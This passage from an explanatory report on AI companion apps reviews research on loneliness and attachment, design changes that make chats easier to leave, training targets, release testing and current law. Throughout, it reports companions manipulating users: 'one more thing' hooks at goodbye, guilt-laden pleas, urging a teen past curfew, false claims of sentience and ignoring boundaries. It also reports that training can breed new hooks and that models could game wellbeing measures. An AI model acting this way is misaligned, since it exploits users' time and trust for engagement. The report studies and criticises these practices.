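| Fang and colleagues | Nothing; people chose their own hours | More loneliness among longer users | Longer use, or whatever led people to chat longer |
| Kirk and colleagues | Relationship-seeking or relationship-avoiding AI | More attachment; no detectable difference in well-being | The AI's manner |
| Zhang and colleagues | Nothing | Lower well-being among companionship users | Unknown |

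This evidence links the increase in loneliness to AI use in general. The French participants chose their own tools, and the Americans who gave up ChatGPT were mostly using it for tasks. The effect of design on attachment is clearer, because Kirk and colleagues changed only how the AI behaved. Design also affects how the AI treats people during a chat. In the trial by Fang and colleagues, an automated classifier judged that the engaging voice ignored users' boundaries in 14% of its messages, compared with 3% for text. Researchers have not yet traced delusions, self-harm or addictive use to a feature that a company added or trained to lengthen conversations.

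Nobody appears to have run the experiment that would settle whether retention features make users lonelier. A company would remove these features, such as attempts to keep users talking after they say goodbye, guilt-inducing notifications and streaks, for a random half of its users and follow both halves for two or three months. It would test the features together because any one of them may have very little effect.

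To detect a difference in loneliness of 0.05 standard deviations, the test needs about 6,300 people in each group who answer the final survey. If half of users answer, the company must enrol about 25,000 in total, which a large app can easily do. The company should identify heavy users by how much they chatted before the test began, because the features may change who becomes a heavy user.

The final survey must also go to people who have left the app. If removing the features lets unhappy users leave, and the company surveys only those who remain, the version without the features will look better than it is. It will look worse than it is if the people who leave are contented users who have friends to see.

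## Changing the design and checking that the change worked

A company can make a companion easier to leave through changes as small as rewriting one reply or as large as retraining the model on a different target. Each change needs its own test, because it may shorten use only by making the product worse, or may not shorten it at all. Much of the evidence on such changes comes from social media, where closing the app doesn't mean ending a conversation with a character.

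### Taking out the pressure to stay

The smallest change is for the company to instruct the model to answer a goodbye with a short farewell. The company also checks the reply for pleas and hooks before sending it. De Freitas and colleagues found that people leave much sooner after a neutral goodbye than after a hook, and the wellness app Flourish doesn't use such tactics. Users lose very little, since they can still keep talking if they want to. Fans of romantic role-play may miss some of the drama, but the change would also remove replies like one recorded by Hiniker and colleagues, in which a companion answered a worry about a 9 o'clock curfew with "Nah, just a few more minutes won't hurt".

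The company can reduce follow-up questions by telling the model to ask only when it needs the answer, and to stop once the user has signalled that they are finished. Hiniker and colleagues found constant follow-up questions in data that included the complete ChatGPT histories of 85 teenagers and young adults, but they didn't test the effect of removing them. Fewer questions could make the companion worse for some people. A shy user may depend on it to keep the conversation going, and a character that never asks about anyone's day would seem uninterested. The company could keep questions about what the user has just said and drop offers to do something more.

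Turning notifications off by default stops the character from contacting users until they allow it, but this may not reduce return visits. In a randomised trial with 205 people, a week without push notifications changed neither how often they checked their phones nor how long they used them. They felt that they were checking less out of habit, but they also worried more about missing something. The effect could be larger in companion apps, because a message from a character who claims to miss the user may be harder to ignore than a news alert. Users who like a morning greeting would have to change a setting to get it back.

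### Showing users the time

An app can also display how long someone has chatted today or this week. *Your screen time app is keeping track* (Zimmermann) followed 242 people and found that tracking made them more aware of their phone use but was less likely to reduce it. *Achieving Digital Wellbeing Through Digital Self-Control Tools* (Monge Roffarello, 2023) summarises a review of such displays, timers and lockouts. The tools reduced device use in the short term but not in the long term, and few of the experiments had a control group. None of this evidence concerns AI companions. A time total doesn't restrict what users can do, but a large number can feel like a telling-off, and some people respond by abandoning the tool.

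Break reminders, like the one in ChatGPT, go further by suggesting that the user stop. OpenAI introduced its reminders in August 2025 and promised to keep adjusting when and how they appear, but its announcement gives no figures on whether they work. Nobody appears to have published a test of break reminders in any chatbot, even though some laws now require companions to show them.

Reminders and time limits have had poor results on social media. *States probed TikTok for years* (Allyn, Goodman and Kerr, 2024) describes internal company documents from a lawsuit, which officials had failed to redact properly. A default prompt after 60 minutes reduced teenagers' use of TikTok from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107. The company judged the prompt by whether it improved public trust, and one executive said that TikTok's videos urging people to take a break were "not altogether effective". TikTok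 replied that the lawsuit relied on cherry-picked quotes and outdated documents. *Efforts to Reduce TikTok Screen Time Often Increase Usage* (University of Mississippi, 2025) reports research suggesting that reminders and limits may lead some users to spend longer on the app.

Optional reminders also reach few people. A former Meta data scientist testified that 0.165% to 0.2% of teenagers properly used Instagram's Take a Break feature while it was opt-in, according to Android Authority's *Apps may keep giving us tools to break our addiction to them* (2026). Instagram now turns it on by default for teenagers.

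A companion app should display the reminder outside the chat, in the company's own voice. If the character delivers it, a line such as "You should get some rest, though I'll miss you" would be another plea to stay. For most users the reminder means only an extra tap, but it could badly interrupt someone who is describing a bereavement.

### Making it slower to continue

A short wait before the app opens has worked much better than a reminder. The Danish Competition and Consumer Authority's *Disrupting Social Media Habits* (2025) reports a six-week experiment with 269 teenagers who had been spending 3 hours and 19 minutes a day on social media. After two weeks, each of them faced one of three obstacles when they opened a social media app: a prompt to reflect, a request to plan their use, or a six-second wait with a calming animation. Daily use fell by about a third, with the largest drop among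 the heaviest users. Their overall satisfaction with social media didn't change.

That is close to the result an auditor would hope for, but exams, holidays or the novelty of the pause could account for part of the fall. *Disrupting Digital Habits Among Danish Adolescence*, a preprint about the same experiment, compares the teenagers with their own first two weeks. Every participant then received one of the obstacles, so there was no group without an obstacle to compare them with.

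A companion app could copy the six-second wait directly. Pauses between turns work differently, because they interrupt a conversation the user has already chosen to start. In *Worth the Wait?*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) studied 324,029 conversations on a French government site where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models. Congestion at the companies running the models, which was unrelated to the visitor, slowed some answers. Each doubling of the wait in the first exchange lowered the chance of a second question by 1.3 percentage points, from a base of roughly 22%. Slower replies also made ordinary ChatGPT users less likely to continue.

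So pauses make some people stop sooner. But a slow reply can drive away someone with a good question as easily as someone typing on impulse, and neither dataset shows whether people were glad they stopped.

In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, Chen and Gero (2026) tested more elaborate obstacles called turn-level frictions, which slow, limit or redirect each exchange with the chatbot. They asked 24 people to write eight short paragraphs: six with a different friction each, one with an ordinary chatbot and one with no AI. People sent the ordinary chatbot an average of 2.1 prompts.

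| Friction | How it changed each exchange | Average prompts | Rise in sense of ownership (5-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think Multiplier | Users had to write at least 20 words and got about half as many back | 3.4 | 1.92 |
| User Echo | Users drafted their own answer before seeing the model's | 3.5 | 1.04 |
| Hold Reveal | Users held down four keys to see the reply | No increase | 1.00 |
| Timer Lockout | Users moved a slider to see the reply for 15 seconds | No increase | 1.21 |
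| Less is More | The model wrote one sentence per turn | 6.0 | 1.38 |
| Elenchus | The model answered only with questions | 3.4 | 2.25 |

All six frictions made the task longer and harder, and made people feel that the writing was more their own. A paragraph took 3.15 minutes with the ordinary chatbot and more than twice as long with Think Multiplier. On average, writing with any of the frictions also took longer than writing without AI. Five of the six improved people's recall of what they had written. Some participants worked around the rules, for example by padding a prompt with repeated letters.

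A company could easily misapply these results to companions. If it limited its character to one sentence per turn to shorten chats, the number of messages might nearly triple, as it did in Less is More. Chen and Gero weren't trying to reduce use. They left out long waits because these seemed disproportionate in a quick exchange, though they thought long waits might suit a product meant to discourage use. Their participants also had to finish each paragraph before moving on, so the study can't show whether someone chatting for company would have stopped instead.

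### Making the companion less human-like

A company can retrain or instruct its model to joke less, claim fewer feelings and show less interest in a bond. The trial by Kirk and colleagues varied the strength of this behaviour from −1 (coldest) to +1 (warmest). Attachment peaked at about +0.5, and the median model released in 2025 behaved like an AI at about +0.28. A company whose character is near +0.5 could therefore reduce attachment by making it somewhat cooler. Users would find it less appealing at first, but participants in the trial came to like the colder versions more over the month.

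Of the participants who said goodbye to the coldest version at the end of the study, 15.8% felt worse afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% for the other versions. The colder versions didn't measurably improve anyone's well-being, so a company can't promise that benefit. The effect on use may also vary between countries. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) found that a more human-like chatbot increased engagement among Brazilian participants but not among all groups, although the comparison was exploratory.

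Removing specific claims, such as a character's claim to be conscious, may take less away from users than making the whole character less warm, because the character can still be funny and kind. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that messages in which the chatbot misrepresented its own sentience were associated with longer conversations, as were romantic messages. This is only a correlation, and it comes from people who had suffered delusions.

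People who are attached to a character may experience any change in its personality as a loss. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) analysed discussions in five online communities of companion users and found that users' reactions depended partly on whom they held responsible and whether they thought the loss was reversible. A company should therefore announce such a change in advance and explain it, and could let existing users move to the new version gradually.

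### Training for something other than time

Training can undo all of these changes. If the company still rewards replies that keep people talking, it may remove the hooks from goodbyes and discover a month later that training has produced new ones mid-chat. Hiniker and colleagues propose prohibiting optimisation for engagement, and designing for attachment only when it serves a specific user goal. But a company that trains on feedback needs some target, and the obvious replacements all have faults.

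Users rate flattering replies more highly, as OpenAI found with GPT-4o. Ratings can also depend on things unrelated to a reply's content. On the French site, Chen and colleagues compared votes on 265 answers that appeared gradually for some visitors and all at once for others. The same answers won 57% of their decisive votes when they appeared gradually and 29% when they appeared all at once. Visitors who saw them all at once more often called them superficial or incorrect. A company training on ratings could therefore raise its scores by changing how the text appears on screen.

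Asking people the next day avoids some of this, but produces little data. Suppose an app hosts a million conversations a day, asks about 2% of them the next morning and gets an answer from one user in ten. That gives 2,000 answers a day, whereas a system like Chai's can label every reply. Each answer also covers a whole conversation, so it doesn't show which reply the user regretted.

Any single measure can also become misleading once a company trains its AI to optimise it. The AI can lower regret by putting people off using it, and can raise the average well-being of current users by driving unhappy people away.

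*RLHS* (2025), one of several proposed solutions to these problems, still trains models on ratings but collects them with hindsight, after simulating the results of the model's advice. When people tried the models, those using the conventionally trained one were slightly more satisfied at first. Once they learned how things had turned out, the model trained with hindsight did clearly better. The researchers supplied the outcomes during the study, so participants didn't have to live with the consequences for weeks.

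*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes judging a person's whole period of use by whether they still endorse it at a chosen later date. This measures satisfaction better than a rating in the moment, but the product may have changed the person by then. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, a month with a relationship-seeking AI made people more interested in AI companionship, so their later approval isn't an independent check on that AI.

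*Position* (2026), which argues for training language models to support well-being, recommends several separate targets, including helpfulness, support, truthfulness and the user's agency. In its example, someone keeps asking for reassurance about a love interest's ambiguous signals. Each comforting reply looks fine alone, but weeks of them can delay an honest look at the situation. Between infrequent surveys, the paper suggests scoring individual replies for behaviour that psychologists link to well-being, such as inviting the user to consider another person's perspective.

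Combining the measures into a single score can let a company make up for more regret with more satisfaction. If the score is the percentage of users who are satisfied the next day minus the percentage who regret the time they spent, a version with 80% satisfied and 20% regretful scores 60, the same as one with 65% and 5%. The company can prevent this trade by setting a ceiling on regret and a floor for well-being, then maximising satisfaction within those limits. It could still game the surveys, so someone outside the product team should choose the questions and keep a few of them out of training.

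### A release test

A company should decide what would count as success before it tests a change. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (2026) describes a system that predicts which versions of a chatbot will raise engagement. The paper treats the prediction only as a way to choose which versions to test, not as a measure of welfare or a reason to launch.

Suppose a company removes the hooks from its companion's goodbyes and adds a six-second wait at opening. It gives the new version to a random 10,000 users for four weeks and keeps another 10,000 on the old one. The day after one randomly chosen session, it asks each user to rate their enjoyment from 0 to 100 and to say whether they regret the time they spent. In each group, 2,000 people answer. The company has set two conditions in advance:

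- **Enjoyment** must not fall by more than 5 points.
- **Regret** must fall by at least 2 percentage points.

The change meets a condition if the whole 90% interval is on the right side of the limit, and fails it if the whole interval is on the wrong side. If the interval crosses the limit, the result for that condition is inconclusive. The change has succeeded if it meets both conditions, and has failed if it fails either one.

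Average sessions fall from 40 minutes to 32. Enjoyment drops by 0.8 points, and the share of people who regret the time drops from 30% to 25%. The table compares this result with three other possible results, all with the same fall in session length.

| Result | Change in enjoyment (90% interval) | Change in regret, in percentage points (90% interval) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The result described above | −2.1 to +0.5 | −7.3 to −2.7 | Success |
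| Regret falls, but the chats become much less enjoyable | −9.3 to −6.7 | −7.3 to −2.7 | Failure |
| Enjoyment holds, but regret barely moves | −2.1 to +0.5 | −1.8 to +3.0 | Failure |
| The averages match the first row, but only 100 people per group answer | −6.6 to +5.0 | −15.4 to +5.4 | No verdict |

Session length isn't one of the conditions, because a server fault would shorten sessions too. The company should still check total time per day, since someone who replaces one 40-minute session with two of 32 minutes is chatting for longer. It should check whether more people have left the app, and ask those who left why. Self-control tools often lose their effect over time, so the company should keep a small group on the old version and repeat the survey after three months.

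Even the successful result could hide harm. Suppose the company divides its users by how much they chatted before the test and finds this:

| Users | Average session before and after | Share who regret the time, before and after | Change in enjoyment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heaviest tenth | 130 → 140 minutes | 48% → 61% | −10 points |
| Everyone else | 30 → 20 minutes | 28% → 21% | +0.2 points |
| All users | 40 → 32 minutes | 30% → 25% | −0.8 points |

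Here "before" means the group on the old version and "after" means the group on the new one. The heaviest users stay longer, enjoy it less and regret it more, but they are too few to shift the average much. With 200 of them answering in each group, the 90% interval for enjoyment runs from about −14 to −6, so the change fails among the people it was mainly meant to help. The company should require a change to pass separately in this group, and survey enough heavy users to tell whether it does.

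Real users do differ this much. In the social media experiment by Allcott and colleagues, self-control problems added an average of 48 minutes of use a day, but the increase was less than 10 minutes for 22% of participants and more than an hour for 32%.

### Whether limits are paternalistic

A limit that spares some users regret could take away a comfort that others can't replace. An adult who looks forward all day to spending two hours with a companion every evening may object to being told to stop. The chat may be the kindest conversation they have that day. Experts haven't resolved this, and participants at the Stanford workshop that Linthicum describes disagreed about how much emotional intimacy a companion should foster and where protecting adults becomes paternalism.

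Some evidence supports the objection. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, only 22% of those who had chatted with a companion for the trial said they had continued after it ended, compared with 62% of those who had played word games, which few people would want a regulator to limit.

Imposed limits have also worked poorly on social media. Association for Psychological Science's *For Young Adults, Limiting Social Media Use Doesn't Improve Well-Being* describes experiments in which researchers told young adults to limit their use to 30 minutes a day. Only 10% of 346 people managed this for even one week. In another study, with a 60-minute limit and daily reminders, well-being was no better than in the control group. Because so few people kept to the limits, the experiments can't show whether doing so would have improved well-being.

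Companies can let users choose whether to limit their time and where to set the limit. When Allcott and colleagues offered people a limit-setting tool, most chose to use it, although they usually couldn't override a limit immediately. Participants were willing to pay to keep the tool after the experiment. Someone who wants two hours with a companion can set a two-hour limit or none at all.

Optional time limits work only if people notice that they can set them. Almost nobody used Instagram's opt-in reminder, whereas the researchers had guided their participants through setting limits. Allcott and colleagues suggest regularly prompting users to consider a limit, or giving everyone a default limit that they can change or turn off. A companion app could ask new users how long they want to spend on it, and ask again each month, outside the chat and without any comment from the character.

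The objection also applies much more to some changes than to others. A plain goodbye leaves users free to talk all night, so a company needs little evidence to justify it. A lockout that adults can't turn off restricts them, so it should have to pass the release test among the people who value the companion most. Optional limits don't fully protect users who don't recognise that they have a problem, but a company can offer them a limit again after a week in which they said they regretted the time they spent.

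## Checking the product against the law

Most rules that apply to AI companions in December 2026 require a company to tell users they are talking to a machine. Few restrict how a companion may keep someone in a conversation, and the most specific American ones mainly protect minors and don't take effect until 2027. A companion can therefore keep adults talking longer than they would choose and still comply with the companion laws now in force in California and New York.

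### What is in force and what is coming

New York's companion law took effect on 5 November 2025 and California's SB 243 on 1 January 2026, according to LexBlog. By June 2026, eleven states had passed chatbot laws, by the count of Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Chatbot laws*. (MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) gives a total of twelve but names the same eleven.)

Several of these laws have not taken effect yet. Washington's and Oregon's take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026), and Idaho's and Nebraska's on 1 July 2027, according to WashU Law. California and New York have each passed a stricter law for minors. The European Union's AI Act has banned certain kinds of manipulation since February 2025.

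| Rule | In force | Limits on prolonging a chat | Penalty or enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, ban on manipulation | 2 February 2025 | For everyone, if significant harm is likely | Up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| New York's 2025 companion law | 5 November 2025 | None | Up to $15,000 a day |
| California's SB 243 | 1 January 2026 | None, apart from break reminders for minors | At least $1,000 per violation to an injured user |
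| Washington's HB 2225 | From 1 January 2027 | For minors | State consumer protection act; users can sue |
| Oregon's SB 1546 | From 1 January 2027 | For minors | Users can sue for fixed damages |
| New York's 2026 law on minors | From 1 January 2027 | For minors, and for users whose age the company hasn't checked | Up to $25,000 per violation |
| California's Adam's Law | Main duties from 1 July 2027 | For minors | Suits by public prosecutors and by children who suffer actual harm |

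The New York figure of $15,000 comes from Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*, which adds that only the state's attorney general can enforce that law. LexBlog is the source for the difference between Washington and Oregon on damages.

### Disclosure and reminders

*N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025) requires a notice to adults and children that "the user is not communicating with a human". The notice must appear at the start of an interaction, though this opening notice is required no more than once a day, and at least every three hours while the interaction continues.

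California's rule for adults is weaker. *Senate Bill No. 243* (California Legislature, 2025) requires a company to disclose that the companion is artificial only if a reasonable person "would be misled" into thinking it was human, so an app that plainly advertises AI characters may never have to. If the company knows that a user is a minor, it must disclose the AI regardless and remind the user every three hours to take a break. An earlier version of the bill would have required a notice every three hours for all users. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, late amendments removed this requirement for users not known to be minors, and the bill lost some supporters as a result.

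Since August 2026, the AI Act has required companies to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with an AI. It has a similar exception for cases where this is already obvious.

Washington's notice will appear every three hours for adults and every hour for minors. MultiState lists New York, Colorado, Georgia, Iowa and Rhode Island as requiring reminders every three hours for all users, and Idaho, Nebraska and Oregon as requiring them only for minors.

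Three hours is a long time even on a companion app. Someone who spent Character.AI's reported average of 80 minutes a day in one sitting would never see a three-hourly reminder and would see an hourly one only once. Most of these notices are also only reminders that the user is talking to an AI. Of the two state laws in force, New York's and California's, only California's requires a suggestion to stop, and social media companies have had poor results with such suggestions.

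### Limits on manipulative design

The AI Act bans "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" that seriously impair someone's ability to make an informed decision. The technique must lead the person to a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The ban covers techniques whose effect is to distort behaviour as well as those with that objective, so a company might not succeed in arguing that a plea its model learned from novels isn't purposeful. Proving harm is the bigger obstacle for a regulator, because an unwanted minute of chat isn't significant harm. The regulator would need evidence of something worse, such as lost sleep over many nights.

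The European Commission's planned Digital Fairness Act is meant to deal with dark patterns and addictive design more directly. It is not law yet, so a company can't breach it.

In December 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules for human-like AI services that deal more directly with how users leave a conversation. The draft would require a reminder after two hours of continuous use and would forbid companies to make inducing dependence a design goal. Emotional companions would also have to offer an easy way out and stop promptly when a user asks to leave, for example with a button or a keyword. An auditor can't find a product in breach of a draft, so anyone checking a product sold in China needs the adopted text, with its date and penalties.

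Among American laws, Washington's has the most detailed wording on how a companion may respond when a user tries to leave. Governor Bob Ferguson signed it on 24 March 2026, according to Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots* (2026). The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) requires reasonable measures against "manipulative engagement techniques" that cause a companion to begin or prolong an emotional relationship with a minor. One listed technique is simulating "emotional distress, loneliness, guilt, or abandonment" when the user wants to end a conversation, cut down or delete the account. Another is making statements "designed to discourage taking breaks". These limits apply if the company knows the user is a minor or directs the companion at minors. SB 243 has no equivalent limits, according to Morgan Lewis' *Washington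 and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026).

### New duties towards minors in New York and California

New York's new law, the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), is much broader. It lists twelve "unsafe AI companion features", including flattery, unprompted questions about the user's emotions and anything framed as the companion's "personal opinions or emotional appeals". It covers any generative AI that holds a continuing conversation, except narrow tools such as customer service bots, so it applies to ChatGPT as well as Replika.

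The law may also affect adults. A company can offer these features only if the user is not a known minor and the company has used an approved method to check. A user's statement that they are over 18 isn't enough. LaCasse notes in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that companies must offer several ways to prove age, including one that doesn't rely on government identification. Companies have had little time to prepare, because Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law on 28 October.

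Supporters and critics disagree about the law's breadth. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) quotes Jim Steyer of Common Sense Media calling it the strongest such law in the country. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told Levy that it is unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". The Business Council of New York State's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* objected to an earlier version because it would have covered tutoring tools and coding assistants, which don't pose the risks of a companion. The exceptions in the final law only partly address this objection, because they don't protect a general assistant that can also discuss other topics.

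California's Adam's Law is named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after using ChatGPT. OpenAI supported it, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026). The law sets limits for children that only a parent can change: one hour per session, two hours a day across a company's chatbots, and no push notifications (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026). A company must also take reasonable measures to stop its chatbot from "discouraging the child from taking breaks", claiming to have emotions, or encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support. Independent auditors will check compliance.

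Adam's Law also deletes SB 243's duties towards known minors. The deletion has no later date attached, so it would probably take effect on 1 January 2027, as California's laws normally do, but the main replacements start on 1 July 2027. California would then not require break reminders for minors for six months, though a sensible company will keep its reminders running.

All these rules depend on knowing who is a child. Adam's Law relies mainly on age information from the phone's operating system or app store, and a company that doesn't determine ages must give everyone the children's protections. The Stanford workshop report that Linthicum describes also favours device-level checks, but says that no trusted third-party system yet exists to run them at scale.

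### How consumer law could reach a hook

General consumer law already protects adults who use chatbots, even if it doesn't mention chatbots. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive or unfair practices, and states have similar laws. Showing that a fear-of-missing-out hook is deceptive requires different evidence from showing that it is unfair.

A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their decisions. If a companion usually follows "I want to say one more thing" with filler, a regulator could argue that the line is a false promise. The company would reply that people don't take a character's small talk literally. The regulator would then need transcripts showing what usually follows the line, and evidence that users believed the promise and acted on it. It would not have to prove that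 the company meant to deceive anyone.

Unfairness doesn't require a false statement, but the regulator has to prove three things:

- **Substantial injury.** The practice causes, or is likely to cause, real harm to consumers. A small harm to a very large number of people can qualify.
- **No reasonable way to avoid it.** Users can close the app, which helps the company. Evidence that people don't recognise the hook as manipulation helps the regulator.
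- **No outweighing benefit.** The harm must be greater than any benefit to consumers or competition.

Findings about enjoyment bear mainly on the last of these. If users stay longer without expecting to enjoy it more, the company can't easily claim that the extra minutes were a benefit. But that alone doesn't prove injury. If an app sent a million hooks a day and each kept someone in the app for 82 seconds, as in the goodbye experiments, users would spend nearly 23,000 extra hours there a day. A regulator would still have to persuade a court that this time was a loss to them. Evidence of next-day regret or lost sleep would help, and evidence of financial loss would help more. Epic Games, for example, agreed in 2022 to pay $245 million after the FTC accused it of using dark patterns to get players to make unwanted purchases. A regulator would therefore find it easier to challenge a hook that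 leads to a paywall than one that leads to more conversation.

The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first breach of this general law. It can obtain an order to stop, and then seek penalties of more than $50,000 for each violation of the order.

European law bans unfair practices that lead consumers to make a "transactional decision" they would not otherwise have made, and the European Commission's guidance counts continuing to use a service as such a decision. A regulator could therefore argue that the ban covers an unfair practice that keeps a user chatting longer, even if the user buys nothing.

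### The FTC inquiry and the lawsuits

In September 2025, the FTC ordered OpenAI, Meta, Instagram, Alphabet, Snap, xAI and the maker of Character.AI to answer questions about their AI companions. It asked how they make money from engagement, develop characters and measure harm to children. An auditor would want similar information. The inquiry is a study, so it can lead to a report or a later case, but it can't itself rule any design illegal.

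Prominent lawsuits over minors' deaths have left questions about design unresolved. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI after the death of her 14-year-old son. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims go ahead. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, such as its failure to check ages, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. She also declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment. The parties then settled, so no jury decided whether the design was defective or had caused the death.

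That ruling matters to an auditor because it treats a companion's features as something a court can examine, like a car's brakes. But it was an early decision by one trial judge, and companies may well raise the free speech argument again because the new state laws regulate what a companion may say.

Time spent is more central to other cases. An analysis for the California Legislature describes a Texas suit about a 17-year-old with autism who became isolated after growing attached to a chatbot. His parents had tried to limit his use. Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT's design fostered psychological dependence. Even if a court accepted these allegations, it would still have to separate the effect of features that prolong use from the effect of what the chatbot said about suicide.

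Levy reports that in October 2026 eight states sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws, alleging that ChatGPT harmed children and deceived adults. If the case reaches judgment, it could show how far general consumer law applies to a chatbot's design.

### Whether disclosure protects anyone

Lawmakers have relied heavily on disclosure. Michal Luria, one of the researchers behind the Center for Democracy and Technology's list of dark patterns, thinks they have misunderstood the problem. She told Karpas that nearly all users know they are talking to an AI, but "that doesn't change how our brain works in response". Karpas compares companions to the Tamagotchi, a 1990s toy whose owners looked after it even though they knew it wasn't alive.

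Luria makes two claims that researchers can test separately. A survey can show how many users know they are talking to an AI, and an experiment can show whether a reminder changes what they do. The evidence on attachment favours her, since people in the trial by Kirk and colleagues became sadder about losing the AI even though they had signed up to talk to one.

There is still a reasonable case for disclosure. If 1% of an app's 20 million users mistook their companion for a human, that would be 200,000 people. Washington's legislature found that minors face a greater risk that companions "may blur the distinction between human and artificial interaction". The state's law also forbids a companion to claim to be human when asked, which protects users who have begun to have doubts. Disclosure doesn't spoil the chat for adults who enjoy it, and an auditor can check for it in minutes, whereas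 auditors might disagree about what counts as excessive praise.

The notices are worth having, but they are poor evidence that a company has dealt with engagement-maximising design. A user who knows that Jessie is a chatbot may still not realise that "one more thing" is a technique for keeping them there. De Freitas and colleagues found that curiosity was less effective at keeping people in the conversation when they suspected manipulation. This suggests A/B testing the standard notice against one that warns of the technique, such as "This character may try to keep you talking when you say goodbye."

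### "One more thing", to an adult and to a 15-year-old

Suppose a user types "good night" and the companion replies, "Before you go, I want to say one more thing." The table assumes that the company has given every notice the law requires and knows each user's age.

| Rule | Adult | 15-year-old |
|---|---|---|
| New York's 2025 law and SB 243 (now) | Allowed | Allowed |
| EU AI Act (now) | Allowed unless significant harm is likely | The same, but exploiting a child's age is a separate ground |
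| US consumer law (now) | Possible breach, hard to prove | Possible breach, somewhat easier to prove |
| Washington (1 January 2027) | Allowed | Arguably banned |
| New York's law on minors (1 January 2027) | Allowed | Unclear |
| Adam's Law (1 July 2027) | Allowed | Arguably banned |

For the 15-year-old in Washington, the message doesn't simulate distress or guilt, so the company's best argument is that the rule on goodbyes doesn't cover it. The state's best argument is that the message is a statement "designed to discourage taking breaks" and that it prolongs an emotional relationship. If the company's records show that it tested several farewells and kept this one because users stayed longer, it would struggle to deny that it designed the message to keep them there.

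Washington would have a much easier case against a companion that begged "Please don't leave, I need you!" But in the goodbye experiments, the hook kept people longer than begging did, so the law's clearest wording applies to the less effective tactic.

Adam's Law requires the company to take reasonable measures to prevent messages that discourage breaks, whether or not it designed them to do so. The company could still argue that going to bed isn't taking a break. By default, though, the hook couldn't keep a 15-year-old past the one-hour limit.

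A user's legal protection can depend on whether the company knows their age. A 15-year-old who claims to be 30 may lose Washington's protection for minors, unless the app is aimed at minors. In New York, an adult whose age the company hasn't checked gets the same protection as a child.

New York's list of unsafe features doesn't clearly cover the curiosity hook, because curiosity isn't obviously an emotional appeal. The law may apply more clearly to a harmless message that withholds nothing, such as "Before you go, one more thing: I liked your story about the dog," because it expresses a personal opinion, which the law bans.
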